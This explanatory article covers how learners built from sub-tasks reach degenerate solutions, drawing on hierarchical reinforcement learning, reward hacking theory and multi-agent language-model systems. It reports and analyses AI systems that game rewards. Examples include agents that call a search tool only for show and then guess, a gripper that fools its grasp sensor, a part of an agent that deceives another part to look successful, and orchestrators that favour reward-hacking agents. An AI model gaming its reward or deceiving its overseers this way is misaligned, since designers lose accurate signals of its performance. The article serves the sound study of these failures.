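# Degenerate solutions in machine learning systems that learn by decomposition

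## How a learner is built from parts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, some parts of the program learn short skills and another part learns when to use them. Researchers have built such systems since the early 1990s, mostly for mazes, video games and robots, and language models that delegate work to other language models now use much the same structure. A *decomposition* is the division of a task into sub-tasks that separate parts learn or carry out. Each part has a *sub-goal*, which is the condition it should bring about, and usually a *sub-reward*, which is its own training signal. A part that learns only from its sub-reward can learn to earn it without helping with the task. A *degenerate solution* is behaviour that scores well in training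 in a way that defeats the purpose of the task or of the decomposition.

### Reward, policy and the trouble with rare success

A robot in a living room must fetch a cup from the kitchen. At every time step, the robot is in some *state* (where it stands, where the cup is, whether its gripper is closed around the cup) and performs an *action*, such as a small turn of a wheel. The state then changes, and the robot receives a number called the *reward*. The designer sets a *task reward*, which signals success at the whole task: 1 when the cup arrives on the living-room table and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that the robot collects more reward.

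Reward that comes sooner usually counts for more. The quantity that the learner tries to maximise is the *return*,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first step and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a cup delivered on the tenth step gives a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. Delivery on the fortieth step gives about 0.016. The return that a policy can expect from a given state is the *value* of that state. Many algorithms work by estimating values. The best known, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and after each step nudges the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate available in the next state.

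The robot's reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. A robot that starts with random movements has to cross the doorway, find the cup, close the gripper and come back before it receives any nonzero reward. Until then, its experience gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Once it has succeeded, the learner still has to solve the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out which of several hundred small movements led to the success.

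### Options

The most widely used way of packaging a skill comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Their *option* has three components:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. It can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. The fetching robot might have an option "go to the kitchen" that can start anywhere in the living room, drives the robot towards the doorway, and stops with probability 1 on the far side. An option may also time out after a fixed number of steps. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a learner can mix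 skills and single actions.

A second policy, above the options, picks an option, waits for it to finish and then picks the next. Given options for going to the kitchen, grasping the cup, going back and putting the cup down, this policy makes four decisions. It learns from the task reward received while its chosen options run.

The definition allows a programmer to write an option's policy by hand or the option to learn it from a sub-reward. For learned policies, Sutton and colleagues assign a number to each state in which the option may end, such as +1 for the right doorway and 0 for the wrong one. The option learns to maximise the ordinary reward it collects on the way plus this final number. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), calls this kind of signal an option reward (pseudo-reward in older papers) and illustrates it with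 a robot that learns to grasp. The option may start when the object is near and ends when the grip succeeds, and the signal is positive when the robot holds the object. The upper level has to learn separately whether grasping helps with the task.

### Managers, workers and reward hiding

The upper part can also issue commands instead of choosing from a menu of skills. The lower part then has one policy that takes the current command as an extra input. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) proposed this design, with the upper part as *manager* and the lower part as *worker*. It allows many levels, so most managers are also workers for a manager above them. Dayan and Hinton demonstrated the design on the task of finding a goal in a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on, with a manager for every area. A manager could order a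 move north, south, east or west into the neighbouring area, or a search of the learner's current area.

This design depends on *reward hiding*, the rule that a manager must reward its worker for following orders, whether or not this serves the level above. Suppose the robot's manager orders "be in the bedroom" while the cup is in the kitchen. A worker that drives to the bedroom earns its full sub-reward even though the trip does not help fetch the cup, while one that ignores the order, ends up in the kitchen by accident and brings back the cup earns nothing.

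Reward hiding lets the worker become good at reaching rooms long before the system has fetched a cup. Early in training, the manager has not yet learned which commands are useful. If the worker's reward depended on fetching the cup, the worker would learn nothing until the manager happened to choose correctly, and the sparse reward would stall both of them. The manager is still responsible for choosing the right room, and its own reward depends on that choice. In Dayan and Hinton's system, the manager also updates its estimates only after moves in which the levels below did what it had ordered, so it never learns from disobedience that happened to succeed. A companion rule, information hiding, gives each level only the information it needs, so the worker receives the command to go to the kitchen without the reason for it, and the manager receives no record of how the wheels turned.

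In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal learner was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, then much faster. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the gap means little. They also say that a drawback of their design is that every worker has to learn to satisfy every command its manager could give, including commands that would never be sensible.

Reward hiding in its pure form leaves the worker with no signal at all that separates a useful sub-goal from a useless one. Later designs have relaxed it. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the scheme with neural networks at DeepMind and tested it on Atari games. Their manager expresses a goal as a direction of change in an internal representation of the state, to be followed over the next ten steps or so. The worker's sub-reward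 at time t is

rᴵ = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to c,

where s is the manager's representation of the state, g the goal it set at that moment, and c the horizon of ten steps. The cosine is 1 when the state has moved exactly in the direction ordered and −1 when it has moved the opposite way. The manager learns from the task reward alone. The worker, however, maximises a weighted sum of the task reward and this sub-reward, so it keeps some stake in the outcome.

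Vezhnevets and colleagues explain that they did not train the whole network in one piece on the task reward because the manager's outputs would then have become internal variables like any others, with no meaning as goals. Keeping a manager that sets goals requires deliberately separating the two training signals.

### A designer's tree of sub-tasks

In the third design, a programmer writes down the whole structure beforehand and the learner fills in the behaviour. The standard example is MAXQ, a method from 1998. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) explains it with a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. The taxi must collect a passenger at one of four marked places and drop them off at another. The learner loses 1 point for each action and 10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger, and gains 20 for a delivery.

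Dietterich splits this into a root task, which calls "Get" and "Put". Both call the sub-task "Navigate", with the destination as a parameter. Because they share "Navigate", the diagram is strictly a graph, though people usually draw and think of it as a tree. For each sub-task, the programmer specifies when it ends, which actions or smaller sub-tasks it may call, and a sub-reward for each state in which it can end, typically 0 for the intended ending and a negative number for any other. The fetching robot fits the same tree, with "cup" in place of "passenger".

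Such a tree lets the learner ignore most of the world in each sub-task. While the taxi is on its way to the passenger, the passenger's destination cannot affect any decision, so "Get" does not need to represent it. However, the programmer has to set the sub-rewards by guessing how desirable each ending is. Even if every sub-task is solved optimally for its own sub-rewards, the overall solution can be worse than the best one the tree allows.

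### Orchestrators and sub-agents

When the learner is a language model rather than a robot, and its task is to answer a large research question, the manager's sub-goals are written instructions. The manager is an *orchestrator*, a language model that splits the question into sub-tasks and passes each to a *sub-agent*, another language model, which works on it and reports back. The structure is otherwise the same as a manager with several workers. The upper level decides what to ask for and when, and the lower level runs for a while, stops and returns control.

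The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describe how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained such an orchestrator. The orchestrator learns by reinforcement learning whether to create sub-agents, how many, and what to tell them. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and nothing they do in training changes them. The reason is credit assignment again. A correct final answer may hide a sub-agent's mistake, and a wrong one does not mean that every sub-agent failed, so a reward for the final answer would be a poor lesson for any one of them. The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

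r = λ₁ · r(parallel) + λ₂ · r(finish) + r(performance)

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, the second rewards it for completed sub-tasks, and the last is the task reward. The weights on the first two, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, leaving only the task reward. The sub-agents receive no reward during this training, so they are closer to options with fixed policies than to Dayan and Hinton's workers. From its own measurements on wide searches, the company reports answers up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent's and a rise from 72.8% to 79.0% in its accuracy score for the items found.

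### Who draws the boundaries

In MAXQ, a designer chooses the decomposition. The same is true of Dayan and Hinton's maze, which they divided into quarters, a choice they admit was fairly arbitrary. It is also true of the experiments by Sutton and colleagues, who assumed that sub-goals were given and left open where they should come from.

Much of the later research tries to let the learner find sub-tasks itself. Klissarov and colleagues describe a family of methods that looks for bottlenecks, which are states the learner must pass through to reach a new region. An early version compares successful attempts with failed ones and picks out states that occur only in the successes. For the fetching robot, this would probably identify the kitchen doorway, and the algorithm would then create an option with a sub-reward for reaching it. The manager in Vezhnevets and colleagues' system goes further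 and generates a new goal at every step, and Moonshot's orchestrator writes new sub-tasks for each question.

The remaining possibility is a human teacher, who can demonstrate a skill or watch the robot and correct it. Some methods derive an option's behaviour from demonstrations, with no sub-reward. Correction is easier when the robot's behaviour is divided into named parts.

### What a decomposition buys, and what it costs

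Klissarov and colleagues argue that hierarchy has several benefits, one of which is *exploration*. A robot that picks wheel movements at random jitters near its starting point, while one that picks at random among "go to the kitchen", "go to the bedroom" and "grasp" soon reaches other rooms and picks things up there. Sutton and colleagues tested this in a simulated floor of four rooms joined by doorways. Learners with ready-made options for reaching the doorways got to the goal much sooner than learners with only single steps, even on the first attempt.

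Credit assignment improves because there are fewer decisions to evaluate. When the cup fails to arrive, the learner can identify which of four options went wrong before it examines any wheel movement. *Transfer* means that skills can be reused in other tasks, so a robot that can reach the kitchen for a cup can reach it for a plate. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal in their maze, the feudal learner could reuse what it had learned about getting around, although it was slow to stop searching the old place. The last benefit is *interpretability*. A person can follow "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" far more easily than a list of forces at the joints, provided that the skills correspond to something a person would recognise, which is often not guaranteed when skills are learned.

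However, decomposition never improves the best performance a learner can achieve in principle. A *flat* learner, one without hierarchy, can in principle express the best policy in single actions, whereas a fixed set of options may rule it out. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which may not work on a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room in the four rooms, a learner using only the doorway options could reach it only by chance while moving between doorways. Finding a good decomposition can also take more experience and computation than solving the task flat, so it is worthwhile mainly when the learner will reuse the skills or can draw on existing data.

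A badly matched split can do substantial harm even when it looks right. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, returned to a four-room world and gave the learner the doorways as sub-goals. Sutton and colleagues had supplied finished skills, but here the learner had to acquire them while it learned the task, and it did substantially worse than plain Q-learning. Jong and colleagues attribute this to pathological exploration at the start of training, not to the half-learned skills. In a second test, they added doorway options after twenty attempts and trained them on stored experience. Performance improved markedly, but a flat learner that replayed the same experience improved just as much. Replay therefore probably caused some of the improvement that earlier papers had credited to sub-goals.

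That should lower confidence in the general case for hierarchy, but it does not refute it. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work* (2019) adds that the theoretical arguments for hierarchy assume options that are already close to optimal, which people seldom have in practice. Its experiments, like those of Jong and colleagues, suggest that hierarchy makes a practical difference through its effect on exploration.

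## What a degenerate solution is and why decomposition invites it

Only some of the reasons the fetching robot might fail to bring the cup involve a degenerate solution. A robot at the start of its training fails because it cannot yet do anything. Its score is low, and more training will usually improve both the score and the fetching. A robot with a degenerate solution already has a high score on whatever it learned from. More training makes the problem worse, because the robot only gets better at the useless behaviour.

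A robot that brings the cup the long way round the sofa is suboptimal, but it still does what its owner wants. No sharp line divides a poor solution from a degenerate one, though researchers have had to draw one to study *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer did not want. A well-known case is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a *base policy*, some reference behaviour such as typical human driving. The definition also uses a *proxy*, a reward that stands in for the true one and correlates with it under the base policy. On this definition, a policy that has learned from the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy does.

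For a hierarchy, a natural base policy is the one a flat learner learns from the same experience. If the hierarchy does worse than that policy at the task while its parts collect plenty of sub-reward, the problem is probably more than ordinary suboptimality. However, this test misses degenerate solutions in which the hierarchy earns the full task reward although one of its levels contributes nothing. Such a hierarchy completes the task but doesn't give the designer the reusable skills or readable plan that the decomposition was meant to produce.

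The boat has one learner and one reward, and the reward is flawed because its designers wanted the boat to race but rewarded it for collecting power-ups. In a divided learner, the task reward can be flawless. For example, a reward of 1 for a cup on the living-room table may describe exactly what the robot's owner wants. A worker can still learn something useless, because it learns from a different reward.

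Systems that learn without decomposition can also reach degenerate solutions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes language-model agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it, then guess the answer from prior knowledge. It attributes such behaviour partly to rewards that check only the final state and leave the intermediate steps unconstrained. A hierarchy that learns from such a reward can be degenerate in the same way at the top level, and every sub-reward adds another place where a degenerate solution can arise.

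### Four cases

Degenerate solutions in a hierarchy take four main forms:

- Good parts fit together badly. Every part does as well as it can at its own sub-goal, a condition that researchers call recursive optimality, and the whole still does the task poorly. No part cheats.
- A part meets its sub-goal in letter only. It satisfies the test for the sub-goal without bringing about what the designer meant, as when a gripper sets off the sensor for a successful grasp by pressing against the table.
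- The hierarchy collapses. The levels remain formally in place, but one of them does no work, for example because the manager issues the same command whatever happens.
- One part exploits another. It raises its own score by misleading another part or by leaving it to deal with the damage.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an extreme version of exploitation. In its hypothetical agent, one part forms beliefs about the world, and another part acts and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the belief-forming part, its easiest way to look successful may be to fool the belief-forming part. Demski and Garrabrant call this a straw design and acknowledge that treating the two parts as separate agents is not very realistic.

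*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that, in systems of language models, orchestrators can favour reward-hacking coding agents when assigning tasks, even though the orchestrators do not adopt the hacks themselves.

### The argument from smaller goals

Demski and Garrabrant have a simpler example of a sub-goal that goes wrong. An agent that builds houses should not start up a sub-agent that cares only about building stairs. Such a sub-agent has no reason to leave room for a kitchen. In a more drastic version, a system with some large aim starts a sub-agent that only tries to make money, and the sub-agent proposes plans that look purely profitable but wreck everything else. Applied to systems that learn, the worry becomes an argument in four steps:

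1. A part helps only if its goal is smaller than the whole task.
2. A part can reach a smaller goal in situations where the whole gains nothing.
3. Strong training finds those situations.
4. Nothing corrects the part unless it also learns from the task reward.

A part almost certainly needs a smaller goal than the whole. Demski and Garrabrant would like sub-goals to "point back" robustly to the main goal, so that the sub-agent cares about stairs only in the context of houses. But a sub-agent that understood everything about houses would be a second house-builder inside the first, so dividing the task would save no work. A worker that had to consider the cup, the owner and the rest of the evening before every turn of a wheel would be in the same position as a flat learner. The part has to know less than the whole, and the difficulty is choosing what it can safely ignore.

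They also ask how a system can get one of its parts to do X, rather than just appear to the wider system to be doing X, without giving that part all of the system's goals. A designer can only reward what a machine or a person can check, so in practice the part always learns from the result of a check.

In *Multi²* (2026), a current example, a language-model planner writes a sub-goal and an executor acts on it. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the task reward is very sparse: 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise. To train the executor, the designers added an internal reward of 1 whenever a program that parses the record of the run detects that the current sub-goal is complete. The executor therefore learns to produce runs in which the parser detects completion, usually by completing the sub-goal. But if the parser also detects completion in runs where the sub-goal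 is incomplete, the internal reward gives the executor no reason to prefer completing it.

### A theorem about narrower rewards

How often do they come apart? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how much it takes for one reward to stand in safely for another. Let J₁(π) be the return that a policy π can expect under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

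J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A learner that moves from policy π′ to policy π raises its proxy reward but lowers its true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, no selection scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner, so leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms clean.

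Ignoring differences in importance can cause the same trouble. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores each room as 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is unsafe because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as the omissions together matter less than any single thing the designer keeps.

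This tolerance disappears once the robot can act at random. Consider the proxy that ignored only the kitchen. A policy that cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing else has an expected score of 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 for the owner. A policy that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so the pair that was safe without random actions is now hackable.

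Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When the learner can choose from all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only in uninteresting cases. Either they rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value and so teaches nothing. The proof relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, F(s, a) is the number of times the policy can expect to take that action there, with later visits discounted, and the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy is then a point in a space with one axis for every pair of state and action. Each reward function picks out a direction in that space as "up". If the true reward and the proxy disagree even slightly about which way is up, and the learner can adjust its policy a little in every direction,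 then some small step goes up on the proxy and down on the true reward.

Considering only policies that are nearly the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, does not help. Both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction, and the proof depends only on that. Restricting the policies to a finite set can help. In a finite environment, the deterministic policies form a finite set, and Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward then has some proxy that is unhackable, ranks the policies differently from the true reward and still gives the learner something to learn from. But this proves only that a safe proxy exists. The designer still has to find it, and having a finite set of policies did not by itself make the proxy safe for the robot that earned reward only for the attic.

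Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies fairly directly to hierarchies, although they do not write about them. With the manager held fixed, the task reward is the true reward and the worker's sub-reward is the proxy. If the sub-reward ranks all of the worker's policies as the task reward does, it may be easier to learn from, but it is not a smaller goal. If it ranks any of them differently, then outside trivial cases the worker can gain sub-reward at the expense of the task. A manager that picks from a short menu of finished skills, without randomness, has only finitely many behaviours and may avoid this problem. A worker with a neural network usually does not, because training shifts the probabilities of its actions by small amounts.

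It is easy to read too much into the theorem. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts two rewards as hackable even when they disagree only about some behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but is very good in reality. A learner will hardly ever find such behaviour by chance. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition in *Correlated Proxies* as the less strict of the two. The theorem shows that smaller goals nearly always leave a gap, but not how much the task loses or whether a learner will exploit that gap.

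### What training finds

Evidence on that point comes mostly from undivided learners. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers hand-wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and trained learners on them. Reward hacking occurred in five of the nine. They also describe a pattern from earlier work on games and simulations, in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A designer who stopped watching during the first phase would have concluded the proxy was fine. Better training can also change behaviour abruptly. In a popular simulation of a running creature, an improved method led the creature to cartwheel, which beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

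Demski and Garrabrant explain the sudden collapse with one form of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people optimise for it. A measure and a goal may agree over the ordinary range of behaviour. Weak optimisation stays within that range, so nothing looks wrong, but strong optimisation reaches behaviour outside it, where nobody has checked that the two agree.

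For a hierarchy, this means that a poorly trained worker may still do the task as intended. As long as driving to the kitchen is the easiest way to earn the sub-reward for being there, the worker drives there. The argument therefore gets stronger as the worker becomes better trained, although hacking in five cases out of nine is far from automatic.

Demski and Garrabrant add a more speculative worry. Designers can specify only so many parts by hand, and beyond that they have to search for a solution by trial and error. The search may produce a part with its own objective. For example, a system whose aim is to make pizza might produce a part that enjoys kneading dough, an aim that is useful in training but differs from making pizza. They consider this a second chance for things to go wrong. They concede that alignment might not be that difficult for parts that people design entirely, or for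 sub-goals that a system sets explicitly. Most of the hierarchies in this literature set their sub-goals explicitly.

### What could correct a part

Under reward hiding, a worker's own learning cannot repair a faulty sub-reward, but the manager, which learns from the task reward, can work around it if it has an alternative. Suppose the robot's "grasp" skill has degenerated into pressing the gripper against the table. The robot stops delivering cups, and the manager's estimate of the value of "grasp" falls. If the manager has another way to pick up a cup, it will switch, and the system can recover even though "grasp" is still faulty. Otherwise, the whole system is stuck with a useless skill.

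The obvious remedy is to let every part learn from the task reward as well, as Vezhnevets and colleagues did with their mixed reward, but this brings back the credit assignment problem that the sub-rewards were meant to solve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how language-model teams learn, explains that if a team shares one reward at the end and spreads it evenly over everything its members did, the signal for each decision weakens as the record grows longer, until it is hard to tell from noise.

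The survey argues this informally and does not prove it. If it is right, the remedy becomes less effective as systems take more steps, which they are already doing. Most of the academic experiments it covers involve 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot reports up to 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5 and 4,000 for its successor, K2.6. The survey describes dense rewards and careful credit assignment as two ways to work out which part deserves credit, so a designer who drops sub-rewards to avoid faulty ones has to find another way to do this.

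### Parts with limited time and limited means

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the picture of single-minded sub-agents in a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), the version of this material that Demski and Garrabrant posted on the forum LessWrong. He thought it assumed parts with long-term goals that then compete with one another. A part could instead work on its sub-goal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. When Shah writes a post, for example, he just tries to write a good one and seldom thinks about how it serves his wider aims, yet he does not recheck every word or squeeze as much information as possible into each sentence. He suggested that a strategy he had never used before might make him consult his overall goals, or that his goal might have a built-in time limit.

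Another commenter, nostalgebraist, made a similar point about outputs. One model they work on can only choose which of several items to show a user, so they argued that even a superhuman system in its place could do little harm. David Manheim replied that the problem does not depend on how clever the part is, because the part cannot have a fully defined goal if the system cannot pass it the full objective.

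Shah's reply works well against the sub-agent that ruins the world to make money, because a worker with only wheels and forty steps to reach the kitchen cannot do that kind of damage. It works less well against a sub-agent that builds a worthless staircase, because this kind of failure needs no long-term goal. A gripper, for example, can learn to fool its sensor within a second or two. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, a time limit or a shorter list of actions usually still leaves a continuous range of stochastic policies, so the sub-reward remains hackable, although the worst outcome is milder.

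A rule that permits only a fixed set of familiar strategies would do more, because it could make the set of policies finite. In the extreme case, an option with a hand-written policy learns nothing, so it cannot learn to abuse a sub-reward, but it cannot acquire a new skill either. Shah's restrictions limit the damage but also rule out some of what the parts might have discovered, which is a good tradeoff for many sub-tasks.

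### Decomposition as an aid to oversight

Some safety researchers have hoped that decomposition would make learning systems safer, because a hierarchy needs human judgement less often, and that judgement can take a long time to provide. If the only adequate measure of a cleaning robot is what its owner would think after hours of inspection, the owner cannot judge every movement in training. In a hierarchy, the top level makes the important choices but makes few of them, so it can learn from the owner's few, late judgements while frequent sub-rewards train the levels below.

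Proponents of this idea concede that the lower levels may not serve the top level's real goals, just as a person may worry that the top level does not serve theirs. This is a large concession because the owner can inspect the parts only through sub-rewards, and a faulty sub-reward makes that inspection unreliable. The arrangement saves human effort only to the extent that the top level supervises the lower levels well.

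Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to use decomposition without any sub-rewards. They call the method *iterated amplification* and intend it for tasks so large that a person can neither do them nor judge the result. One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A planner could wait ten years to see how each turns out, which is a slow way to train anything. But a person can split the question into usefulness, cost and risk, and can split each of those again. Training repeats four steps:

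1. A person takes a question and breaks it into sub-questions.
2. Copies of a model answer the sub-questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that answer directly, by imitation.

At first the model's answers are worthless, so the person works unaided and can answer only easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the model's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer in turn. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person asks the first model questions and combines its answers. Nobody has to write down a reward, because the standard for a good answer lies in how the person combines the model's answers.

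Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a hard-coded algorithm in place of the person. One problem was to find the distance between two points, x and y, in a network of 64. The algorithm queried the model for the first point z on the path from x to y, checked directly that z was next to x, queried the model for the distance from z to y, and added 1. The model learned all five problems, at worst modestly more slowly than with ordinary training on correct answers. It took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm, depending on the problem, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say these experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

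They also argue that copies of a model are easier to coordinate than a team of people, because each copy learns only to solve the problem it is given, so nobody has to manage incentives or office politics. This is fair for the version they tested, in which the model imitates answers and has no sub-reward to exploit. But they expect that many important applications would instead derive a reward from the combined system and train the model to maximise it. Training would then push the model to find gaps between the proxy and the goal, and the argument from smaller goals would apply again.

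Demski and Garrabrant object that the method is demanding for the person at the top, who must know how to break a problem into easier pieces and also avoid starting a harmful computation anywhere in the tree. For instance, someone with an enormous number of copies might use them to search through every possible solution for the one that looks best. That is strong optimisation of a proxy, which leads to the problems described by Goodhart's law, and it can happen even when each copy does exactly what the person asked. The toy problems cannot settle the matter, because the algorithm that chose the sub-questions was fixed in advance and each problem had a correct answer to compare with.

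### A small test against reward hacking

Few studies have directly tested whether decomposition reduces reward hacking. *The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) describes a system in which a planner sets goals, a coordinator passes them on and executors carry them out. All three are small neural networks in the style of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The paper is about embodied AI, such as robots, but Sahoo and Junkin trained the system on 1,000 samples from a public collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. They report that splitting tasks into 12 to 25 steps made reward hacking 34% less frequent across four types of failure. Hacking was most frequent at about 4 to 8 steps.

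The evaluation used 50 samples, with between 0 and 25 for each type of failure, according to Sahoo and Junkin. With 25 samples, a single case changes the rate by four percentage points. If half of the 50 samples showed hacking at one depth of decomposition and the rate was 34% lower at another, the counts would be 25 and 16 or 17, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Sahoo and Junkin ran no significance test, and they describe the work as a position paper in their submission checklist.

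A more basic weakness is that nobody confirmed that the flagged samples contained hacks. The system classified its internal activity as "reward tampering", "specification gaming" or "normal" using thresholds that Sahoo and Junkin chose on validation data. A proxy reward should at least tend to rise with the true reward, but on the test samples it tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.283. Sahoo and Junkin acknowledge that the link between depth and hacking is only a correlation, and that the curve might reflect a simple bottleneck in the networks' capacity. Even at face value, the result would not favour decomposition as such, since hacking peaked at a moderate amount of it.

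## When every part is optimal and the whole is not

A hierarchy can do its task badly even though every part does exactly what its designer intended. The standard terms for this come from Dietterich's work on MAXQ. He separates two ways in which a policy for the whole hierarchy can be the best possible:

- It is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest return of all the policies that the hierarchy allows.
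- It is *recursively optimal* if every sub-task earns as much as it can in ordinary reward and sub-reward together, given how the sub-tasks below it behave.

A recursively optimal policy is itself one of the policies that the hierarchy allows, so it can at most equal the hierarchically optimal one. The best flat policy is at least as good as either. Therefore

J(flat) ≥ J(hierarchical) ≥ J(recursive),

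where J is the expected return of an optimal policy of each kind. The gap between flat and hierarchical is the price of restricting the learner to a fixed set of sub-tasks. The gap between hierarchical and recursive arises because the sub-tasks optimise separately. MAXQ learns a recursively optimal policy, so it can suffer from both.

### Two doors

Dietterich's example is a maze with two rooms. A robot starts somewhere in the left room, must reach a goal in the right room, and loses 1 point for every move. The programmer splits the task into "Exit", which ends when the robot leaves the left room by either of its two doors, and "GotoGoal", which ends when it reaches the goal. Both doors carry a sub-reward of 0, since either gets the robot out. For "Exit", the robot therefore learns the shortest way out of the room. From some squares, the shortest way out is through the lower door, even though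 that door is six moves from the goal and the upper door is only two.

The loss is easier to see with larger numbers. Suppose the robot stands at a point with these distances:

| Route | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Far door | 5 | 4 | 9 |

"Exit" earns −3 through the near door and −5 through the far one, so it learns to use the near door. "GotoGoal" then takes the shortest path from there, and the robot needs 15 steps instead of 9. Neither sub-task can improve by its own measure, so more training will not help. The level above cannot help either, because in the left room it can only call "Exit", which does not let it specify a door.

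The fix is to give each exit a sub-reward that reflects the reward still to come after leaving through it. With a sub-reward of −12 at the near door and −4 at the far door, the totals are −3 − 12 = −15 and −5 − 4 = −9, so the optimal policy for "Exit" is to walk to the far door. Dietterich points out that if the programmer guesses these values correctly, and every action is available within the sub-task, the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal.

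Only the difference between the two values matters, and here it is 8. The near door is the right choice only when it is more than 8 steps closer than the far one. A rough guess at the difference would give the right behaviour from only some starting points. If a programmer guessed 3, the robot would choose correctly from its present position, where the near door is 2 steps closer, but wrongly from a position where that door is 5 steps closer.

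A learner can also work out the exit values itself. Dietterich describes a 1995 method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves all the sub-tasks, recalculates each exit's value under the resulting policy, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole hierarchy repeatedly, which is not always faster than solving the original problem without the hierarchy. In his own experiments, Dietterich gave every unwanted exit the same penalty, such as −100. He reports that this worked very well, though it cannot rank the acceptable exits.

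Another fix is to replace "Exit" with two sub-tasks, one for each door. Each then has a single ending, and the level above learns from the task reward which one to call. According to Dietterich, nobody had noticed the problem before because earlier work used sub-tasks with a single ending, where it does not arise. The drawback is that there are more sub-tasks to train and more for the level above to choose from.

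A small mistake in defining the sub-tasks can do much more harm than wasting six steps. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer defines success in the right room much as in the left, so that the sub-task succeeds if the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the left room. "Exit" then returns it to the right room, and it loops forever while both sub-tasks succeed every time. Counting only the goal as success fixes this, but Dietterich warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

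Ties are a further difficulty. If both doors were 4 steps away, "Exit" would have two equally good policies, and the problem at the level above would depend on which one "Exit" learned. Dietterich's algorithm breaks ties in a fixed order, so the choice is predictable, but it may still be the worse one for the overall task.

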